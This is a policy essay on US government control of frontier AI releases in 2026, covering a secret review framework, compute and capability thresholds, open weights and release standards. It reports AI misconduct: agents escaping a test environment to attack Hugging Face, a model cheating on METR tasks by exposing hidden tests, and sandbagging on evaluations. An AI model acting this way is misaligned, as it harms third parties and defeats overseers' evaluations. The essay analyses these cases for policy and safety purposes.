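The government was less forceful with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. It asked the company to limit the model to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI agreed, and launched the model publicly on 9 July after about two weeks of restricted access. Nobody has published a directive or a legal basis for the request. OpenAI may have thought the delay reasonable, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its newest product overnight.

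In mid-July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that officials were now deciding which organisations could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The order's milder wording had developers "collaborate" with the government on the choice. On 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

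### The framework that companies could read but not copy

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete, but it would not disclose the contents or say who had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the tests for covered models but not the framework itself. When asked about this, an official said the administration was not going to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified.

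The next day officials presented the text to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies in the room relied largely on memory afterwards. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people familiar with the process said they still did not know how to approach the government, who would examine the models, or how to tell whether a model was covered. One of them said the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The order had set up the framework largely to answer these questions.

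The final text also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks before. The White House said it was still working with industry on how to apply the framework.

Smaller companies knew less. Fortune reported that much of the industry could not see the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that developers of open-weight models were mostly absent from the preview. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups called for the details to be published. Critics of licensing had predicted that it would give large companies this advantage, which arose here under a scheme that officially involves no licensing.

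### The lawsuit for the text

On 7 August the non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for federal records. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The group asked the court to order disclosure of the unclassified material by 30 September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In its account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects to the executive branch choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, who may release models and who may use them.

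The government's answer came on 30 October. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that accompanied the refusal:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- Another seven pages are a draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. The government cites it as the record of the legal authority for the framework.
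- The remaining 46 pages are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model.

The earliest of those messages is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners for access more than a month before they finished the framework meant to govern how partners were chosen.

The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also says that the partner lists come from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence, and that the draft order is privileged legal and policy advice. Some of this is plausible. For example, anyone who wanted to steal powerful hacking tools would be interested in a list of the organisations with early access to them. It is harder to see why the government must keep all seven pages of a voluntary framework secret, including any deadlines or procedures, when companies without security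 clearances may need to follow it. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

### The September accord and the task force

In late September Trump agreed to a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is a set of voluntary safety commitments, which he described as "morally binding". The companies met officials on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

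Outside auditors could improve on self-assessment if they have enough access and independence. But the accord relies on a company's own controls, and none of its commitments with dates sets a standard for release or limits what the government may ask of a developer.

Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force in October and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its head, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, said the group was considering mandatory incident reports. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The group's charter also covers standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation could do, according to Hindustan Times'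 *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Democrats objected that a task force is no substitute for enforceable rules. They won both houses of Congress in November, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects them to question agencies and companies, including about how companies test models before release.

### What speed achieved

The government acted on Fable three days after its release, faster than any new law or ordinary rule could have. In response, Anthropic tightened its filter, promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, and offered staff and computing power for official tests, though it described part of this as a continuation of existing work. It also began to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The scale would rate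 a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides had no agreed way to judge the Amazon report.

The best security argument for the directive is based on the risk of a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and doesn't depend on the flaws Amazon found. Fable and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, and Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find such a jailbreak. If that happened early, people anywhere in the world could use skills that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. A pause of a few weeks would have some value if the government used it to protect its own systems. Executive Order 14409 had set deadlines of 2 July for several steps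 of that kind, and the controls ended on 30 June.

It is not known whether the pause helped. The government has not said how much it improved its defences in those 18 days, and at least one related project was late. The order required a clearinghouse for software flaws by 2 July, but CNBC reported in mid-July that the White House had only just launched it. A universal jailbreak was still possible when Fable returned on 1 July, so that possibility alone can't have been the standard for keeping a model off the market. The new filter, the official tests or the extra time may have changed the decision, but the government did not say which.

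### What the missing rules cost, and whom

The directive's most awkward effect was to cut off partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software, because it covered that model as well as Fable 5. Some American organisations waited two weeks for access. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other American and foreign partners. A published procedure would have given someone a reason to ask in advance whether an order about a public model should also cover a restricted one.

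Ordinary customers lost a service without warning and had no way to know when it would return. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to plan for sudden withdrawals, perhaps by using open models they can run themselves or by avoiding the newest models. Moving customers to open models could defeat the purpose of the controls, because no directive can switch those models off. Senate Democrats also complained that governance was unpredictable and warned of the security risk from cheap Chinese AI, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*. One shutdown is unlikely to have changed many purchasing decisions, but repeated ones might.

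Developers could not plan either. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay secret. She points out that export-control rules for encryption and computer hardware have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could then predict whether they needed a licence. A developer might design a model to score just below a public threshold for AI, but that is a reason to choose the measure carefully and revise it.

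The lack of a deadline matters most to companies without bargaining power. OpenAI moved from a restricted launch to a public one in about two weeks, with the government's close attention. A small developer might wait much longer, and nothing in the published order would entitle it to an answer. Organisations that want early access face a similar problem. In August, De Mooy counted roughly 100 approved organisations and found no published criteria for joining them. This leaves out many researchers, small firms and civil society groups that cannot negotiate with the White House.

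When the government keeps its reasons secret, outsiders also cannot rule out bad motives. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that on 27 August a federal judge found the label to be unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The ruling concerned a different measure by a different department, so it does not show that the Fable directive was retaliation, and the restriction on OpenAI suggests that officials had wider worries about cyber capabilities. But the government cited national security in both cases, and a court found that reason baseless in one of them. A written explanation in June would have let Anthropic contest the facts, and it would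 also have helped the government if its concerns were sound.

Anthropic could have gone to court over Fable but would probably have gained little, since the controls ended after 18 days and the dispute over the supply-chain label took months to reach judgment. It said publicly that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if every model with a narrow jailbreak had to be withdrawn, nearly all new releases would stop, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

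Secrecy has also deprived the government of evidence that would help it write better rules. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, De Mooy writes. Outsiders therefore don't know how many models the government has reviewed, how long the reviews took, or whether reviewers found any dangers that the developers had missed.

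## Which models and which kinds of release should a rule cover?

A rule on releases needs a coverage test so that developers know whether the rule applies to their models. In the United States, the NSA keeps its threshold classified, so companies have to guess. A public test should be easy to check, ideally before training starts, and should identify the models that could do serious harm. No measure now in use does both. The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to estimate but only loosely related to how dangerous the model is, and nobody can test a model for danger before it exists.

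### Training compute

To decide which models a rule covers, legislators have mostly relied on training compute, the number of basic arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. For some language models, a developer can also estimate it as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

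The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list which computation counts toward that threshold. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers count the computation used to generate private training data, even data they threw away, and the computation behind any existing weights they built on. They don't count safety tests, failed experiments, or the training of a larger model whose answers they used to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

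California's threshold is ten times Europe's. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. The statute does not mention computation used to generate training data, so a developer could reach different totals for the same model in California and in Europe.

A major advantage of compute is that developers plan it in advance. The EU requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins. Outsiders find the figure harder to check because the developer holds the records. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that actually used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

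A threshold based on training compute is weak because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They also expect companies to arrange their accounting so that models fall just under a threshold, which would lead regulators to audit training runs without making anyone safer.

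A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Many of them will be well behind the frontier.

A training threshold also ignores the computation a model uses when it runs. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they have longer to reason. A trillion-parameter model needs roughly 2 × 10¹² operations to write one token, so 10 million tokens of reasoning on one problem take only 2 × 10¹⁹, less than a millionth of the computation used to train it. Adding this to the training total would barely change it, although the extra reasoning might determine whether an attack succeeds. A regulator would do better to test the model with as much computation as a determined attacker could afford,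 and to test again when computation gets cheaper.

### Money, capability and the company

California legislators added a cost test to SB 1047, which was later vetoed, because critics had complained that cheaper computing would bring more and more models over its compute threshold. Under a cost test, however, cheaper computing can take models out of the rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their models down, covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. The trillion-parameter model above needs about 67 million chip-hours, based on the chips and efficiency in one of the Commission's own examples. That computing costs $135 million at an assumed $2 an hour but $94 million at $1.40, so the lower price would take the model out of the rule without making it any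 less dangerous. Officials can easily check the price, but they still need the developer's figures for the amount of computing.

Revenue is the easiest of these measures to verify, since companies already keep accounts, but it mainly shows whether a developer can afford to comply. The Kill Switch bill applies only to operators that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year, so it would not cover a rich laboratory with no products yet. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) closes that gap by letting high research spending count in place of revenue. It covers only developers whose models also take more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

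Such figures also result from political bargaining. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, legislators raised SB-53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold to address opposition to the bill.

Measured capability is the criterion closest to what a regulator wants to know. But someone has to test each model, the developer learns the result only after spending most of the money needed to build it, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold later if dangerous models become cheap to train.

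In principle, the EU already uses a capability test, based on whether a model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. A developer can rebut it by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The standard rises as the best models improve, so a model that could help attackers last year may no longer count as one of the most advanced, even though it can still do everything it did before.

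Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative is to regulate large companies, so regulators don't have to count operations. Inspectors can look at everything a covered company does, including small models and models it never sells. However, this approach does not cover dangerous models from anyone else.

### Three models put through the tests

To see how the tests differ, suppose careful evaluation has found that an old model is of little use to attackers but two newer ones could do serious damage.

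- The old model is the trillion-parameter one described above. It took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and belongs to a company with $5 billion in revenue.
- The distilled model has 20 billion parameters. A start-up with $40 million in revenue trained it on 10 trillion tokens, of which a much larger model wrote 1 trillion. The training took 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and writing the 1 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10²⁴ more.
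- The retrained model began as an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A group with no revenue used another 10²³, costing about $110,000, to remove its safeguards and make it better at hacking.

| Test | Old model | Distilled model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10²⁵ operations | Wrongly caught, unless the company rebuts the presumption | Missed | Covers the original developer, misses the group |
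| California: 10²⁶ operations | Wrongly caught | Missed | Covers the original developer, misses the group |
| Training cost above $100 million | Wrongly caught at $2 per chip-hour, left out at $1.40 | Missed | Depends on whether the original training counts |
| Revenue above $500 million | Wrongly caught | Missed | Missed |
| Measured capability | Rightly left out | Caught, if somebody tests it | Caught, if somebody tests it |
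| Rules attached to large companies | Caught with everything else the company does | Missed | Missed |

Neither California's rules nor the EU's cover the group that retrained the open model, but the reasons differ. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, and the group used far fewer. In the EU, someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, that threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ operations, 500 times what the group used.

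Whether a rule covers the distilled model also depends on who made it. If the large company had made it, rules attached to the company would cover it. EU rules might cover it too, because they treat a developer's later work on one large training run as the same model, but it is unclear whether a distilled model with its own training run would count as such work.

Whether combining tests helps depends on how they are combined. The Kill Switch bill and Anthropic's framework both require a large model and a large company, so they exempt small firms but cover neither of the dangerous models. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, proposed several criteria, any one of which would put a model in the higher-risk class. One of them, having more than 10 billion parameters, covers all three models, along with a great many harmless ones.

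It seems better to use an easily calculated measure only to decide who must test, and to base the heavier duties on the test results. A regulator would also need a way to add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can designate an individual model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This would work for the distilled model if someone noticed what it could do, but it would do much less about the retrained one, whose weights are already public.

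### When does an updated model count as a new release?

Companies now constantly retrain their models, adjust their safeguards and connect them to new tools, often without changing the name. Requiring a review of every change would overwhelm the regulator, but if a rule applied only to the original version, it would soon fail to cover the version in use.

The EU avoids the question of which releases to cover by regulating a model continuously. Its rules treat all development by the developer after the main training run starts as part of the same model, and the developer must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. This leaves no gap in coverage between versions, but outsiders have no obvious moment to step in.

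California requires developers to publish a report before or when they launch a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers describe in their safety policies how they decide when a change is substantial. They know their models best, but they have a reason to call a change minor.

Anthropic's framework has a more useful test. A developer would publish a new report if a model was materially more capable than anything it had already deployed, or had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. The safeguards condition matters because a rule based only on training would have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a single release, despite the difference in their safeguards.

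A loophole remains if a company improves a model in many small steps, none of them "material". Comparing each version with the last formally assessed one would close it.

New tools are harder to regulate because letting a model run commands on a computer can make it far more dangerous without changing its parameters. The EU's one-third rule for outside modifiers measures only training, so it would not count this change. Anthropic's framework mentions adding "a major new capability", which might cover such a tool. A clearer rule would name the abilities that require a new review, such as acting on outside systems without a person's approval.

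A developer can also release the same model to different audiences over time. Under California's rule, a developer deploys a model when it gives any outside party the model to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A limited launch to trusted partners would therefore count. The report Anthropic proposes would be required only when a model becomes generally available, by which time partners might have been using it for months.

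Developers should not need permission to strengthen a safeguard. If Anthropic had needed a new review for the filter it added to Fable 5 in June, only the version with weaker safeguards would have been available until the review ended.

### Open weights

A regulator can prevent harm from an open-weight model itself only before the weights are published. Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the Kill Switch bill's two sponsors, said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because a company can't fix copies that people have already downloaded (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*).

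People also remove the safeguards quickly. Meta published its Llama 2 model in 2023 with a 27-page guide to responsible use, and others soon posted a version without the safety features. One of Harris's students installed that version on a laptop in 15 minutes and found its answers compelling but not fully coherent. Hugging Face eventually took down a model trained to produce hate speech, but by then users had downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it remained available elsewhere. These models were weak by today's standards, but the methods of removing safeguards work on stronger models too.

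A review of an open-weight model should therefore assume that someone will remove the safeguards and retrain the model for the most harmful use it is suited to. Under a strict standard Harris suggested, a developer could publish weights only if removing the safety features would take about as much effort and money as training a similar model from scratch. A model that is harmless even without safeguards should also pass, and Harris agrees that many open models pose no threat.

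This puts most of the responsibility on the original developer, as the EU's rules do. The Commission set its one-third threshold partly because a developer can't reasonably foresee what such extensive retraining will do to a model's risks. By implication, the developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes, and removing safeguards takes only a small change. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

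#### Developers abroad

EU law applies to anyone who offers a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Uploading weights to a public site for download in the EU counts as offering the model, and whoever uploads it is responsible, not the site. A developer can avoid the law's duties by clearly excluding the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product there, that company takes on the duties.

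A rule that covers foreign developers would be hard to enforce, because a developer with no staff, assets or sales in a country has little to lose by ignoring its fines. Officials could put pressure on hosting sites and cloud companies, or forbid businesses from using the model, but these measures would not stop a criminal who already has the files.

It matters a good deal because open models are now close behind. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Among the leading open models are China's GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that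 companies pay Anthropic for, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

The four-month figure is less precise than it looks. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, reports that the lag on Epoch's index has ranged from roughly three to seven months since early 2025. It also warns that such comparisons use simple set-ups without the coding tools that models are trained to work with. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. A general index also can't show the lag in one dangerous skill, such as hacking.

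Even so, a rule that restrained only closed models would probably gain only months before people could download something similar. If closed models usually acquire a dangerous skill first, the lag also gives regulators and defenders a few months to test for it, repair vulnerable systems and decide what to do about open models before they catch up.

#### The case for publishing weights

Open models have large benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company, researchers can examine its internal workings, and no developer or government can switch it off overnight. The AI Act cites research, innovation and economic growth as reasons to exempt open-source developers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and appointing a representative in the EU. The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model free of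 charge, and it does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The strongest argument against restricting open weights is that a release may add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and tools already create. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or another open model, blocking the release hurts the model's users a good deal and protects almost nobody. The argument is weaker when the only comparable model is closed, because its developer can refuse requests and ban users. Publishing the weights of a similar model then adds risk even if the two score the same on tests.

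The rule therefore has to define what counts as existing. SB-53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to what earlier models already provide. This is harsh on a developer whose model adds nothing new. But if each release were compared only with the last, a long series of slightly more dangerous releases could add up to a large increase in risk without any of them failing the test. A regulator could allow comparison with models already available and also limit the total increase in risk.

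### Models that nobody has released

A rule limited to public release would not have covered the unreleased model involved in the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced cyberattacks, and its agents got out of the controlled environment and attacked without human direction, the Washington Examiner reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

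Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It might not have applied to the breach either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and counts incidents only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI's agents were in a test and used a model that customers could not get. A lawyer might argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and it would still have to cover a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use.

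The exclusion makes sense because testers need to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every simulated attack to the government might run fewer tests. The bill could keep the exclusion for events inside a test while requiring companies to report any effect on real systems outside it.

California goes further on internal use. Large developers must review the risks before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the law's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

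The EU's position is less clear. The Commission treats some internal use as equivalent to selling the model, but only if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A security test seems to meet neither condition. For a model that will later go on sale, the duty to manage risks begins when the main training run starts. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and no court has yet explained how to reconcile the duty with this exclusion.

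Under Anthropic's framework, a developer's six-monthly risk reports would also cover internal models if they were substantially riskier than the models it offers to customers. The public would then learn about a dangerous model, but possibly months after staff began using it.

Other proposals would require a review before a company uses a model to help build its successor. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the data scientist Lorica (2026), who is generally wary of new AI rules, finds this more practical than most proposals, but he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research. Public use may reveal little about what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools and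 training systems, and the delay would expose customers to the model first.

Reviewing every internal version would be impractical, because a developer produces many during training and discards most. Regulating what an internal model can access would be more workable. A rule could require only basic security for a model in an isolated environment, but require an assessment before a model gets access to the internet, the company's own code or the systems that train its successors. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so the rule would also have to require evidence that the isolation works.

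## What counts as too dangerous to release, and can it be measured?

A coverage test decides which developers must follow a rule. The rule also needs a standard for holding a model back, and legislators and companies have proposed three kinds. A harm threshold lets the government stop a model that could cause more than a stated amount of damage. A capability threshold bars the release of a model with a named dangerous ability unless the developer has adequate safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Under this standard, the developer may release the model only if the argument holds up.

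| Standard | What someone has to show | Evidence | Who usually has to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | The release could kill more people or destroy more property than the law allows | A forecast of what attackers would do, how much the model would help them and how well defences would work | The government |
| Capability threshold | The model can do a named dangerous task, and if so, its safeguards are strong enough | Tests without safeguards, then attempts to break the safeguards | An evaluator for the ability, the developer for the safeguards |
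| Safety case | The model is acceptably safe in the form in which people will use it | Any of the above, joined in one argument | The developer |

The burden of proof matters so much because the evidence is usually inconclusive. A developer can release a model with unclear test results if the government has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety.

### A level of harm

Business Today reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if the danger was both foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to be great enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or severely injure more than 50 people. It would have to come from a cyberattack, the creation of a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. Officials would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the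 model, so the burden of proof would fall on the government.

Clear numerical thresholds limit officials' discretion, which has some value after the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 in June without explaining its concern. But they also exempt models that fall just below them. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI*, the draft bill would not cover a model with a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage.

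A bigger difficulty is that risk depends on probability as well as the amount of damage. A 50% chance of $900 million in damage is an expected loss of $450 million, but it falls below the threshold. Damage of $2 billion is above the threshold, even if its probability is 1% and the expected loss is only $20 million. A judge would have to decide whether a 1% chance is "foreseeable".

The word "imminent" may matter even more. Criminals might need months to learn what a new model can do, so a judge could find that no disaster was imminent on the day of release even if the model made one much more likely within a year. In its June framework, Anthropic had suggested a lower bar, under which an agency could act when an assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" that remained despite the safeguards. The framework also covered automated AI research, which the draft bill doesn't list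 as a cause.

Anthropic told Reuters that the draft represents its framework's proposals. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House bill uses the same figures of $1 billion and 50 people, but it defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", without requiring it to be imminent, and its list of weapons also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

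Other proposals set different thresholds. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, proposes making developers strictly liable for an event that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys $1 billion of property. According to Fortune (2026), an Illinois bill that Anthropic supports, SB 3261, would create a reporting system for incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Such thresholds are easier to apply in a liability law than in a release decision, because a court can count deaths after a disaster, while a regulator has to predict them.

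### A dangerous capability

With a capability threshold, evaluators only have to find out what the model can do, without forecasting how many people will die. Anthropic's lobbyists seem to want something like this. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft bill aimed to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and remains sharply critical of the draft.

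Developers already use such thresholds, and crossing one rarely stops a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It released them with safeguards it considered sufficient.

To work, a rule must specify how strong the safeguards must be for each level of ability and how much risk may remain. Company policies offer little help. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. Many policies use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could measure.

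Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Amazon, tried to make one such threshold testable in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They defined "material uplift" as how much the model increases an attacker's capability beyond what public tools such as internet search already provide. They asked non-experts, typically people with a college course or two in a relevant science, to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in controlled scenarios.

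One group used the model from the start, and another had no access to it. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, so the researchers could distinguish the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

In all four fields, graders rated instructions in some of the plans written with the model as equivalent to an expert's. But the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. A regulator would therefore have found a problem in four fields by asking whether the model could give expert-level instructions, but in only one by asking whether it helped more than public tools. Anthropic's draft bill would not cover radiological attacks, because its list of causes includes biological weapons but not radiological ones.

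### A case the developer must make

Stelling and her co-authors describe three arguments that developers typically use in a safety case. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do it but claims that safeguards would prevent the harm. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions.

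The simplest argument that a model is safe to release is that it cannot cause serious harm, but developers of the strongest models are becoming less able to make that argument. OpenAI could not make it about cyberattacks for GPT-6 Astra, which met the company's Critical threshold, so OpenAI had to rely on safeguards and on evidence about the model's behaviour.

A safety case also needs a definition of "acceptably safe". Under the FRONTIER Act, the mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, considering the probability and size of both. The principle is sensible, but nobody knows the probabilities, and a developer could claim large benefits to justify a large risk to other people.

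Developers also choose which dangers to discuss. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are immature. A safety case can be sound on every danger it covers and still omit a serious one. The reviewer therefore needs enough expertise to look for missing dangers as well as check the evidence.

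### From a test result to a release decision

Whichever standard the law adopts, the evidence comes largely from tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules relies on methods that do not yet exist for evaluating severe risks. Companies do test for these risks, but the reasoning from test result to release decision can fail at several points.

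Testers may miss an ability if they use the wrong prompts, give the model unsuitable tools or stop it too soon, so a poor score may only reflect poor testing. Refusals cause a similar problem. If a model declines a dangerous task, its safeguards worked, but testers don't learn whether it could have done the task. It therefore makes sense to leave refusals out of a capability score, as *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, does.

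The model may also detect that it is being tested. It could then behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse on dangerous tasks, which researchers call sandbagging. Good results from such a model are weak evidence of how it will act after release.

Safeguards that hold in the laboratory may weaken in use, as Fable 5's did within days. An average refusal rate can be misleading because attackers can try again. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, an open-weight model, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. As a rough illustration, if each attempt at a harmful request had an independent 11.1% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Users can also retrain Beam to stop refusing.

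Finally, a model may do well on laboratory tests without helping anybody cause harm, because a real attack involves obstacles that the tests leave out. The biology trial described below is the best evidence of this.

### How capable is GPT-5.6 Sol?

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its public release (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the "50% time horizon". A model with a horizon of ten hours succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person about ten hours.

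METR found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to judge its answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's ability depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

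| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
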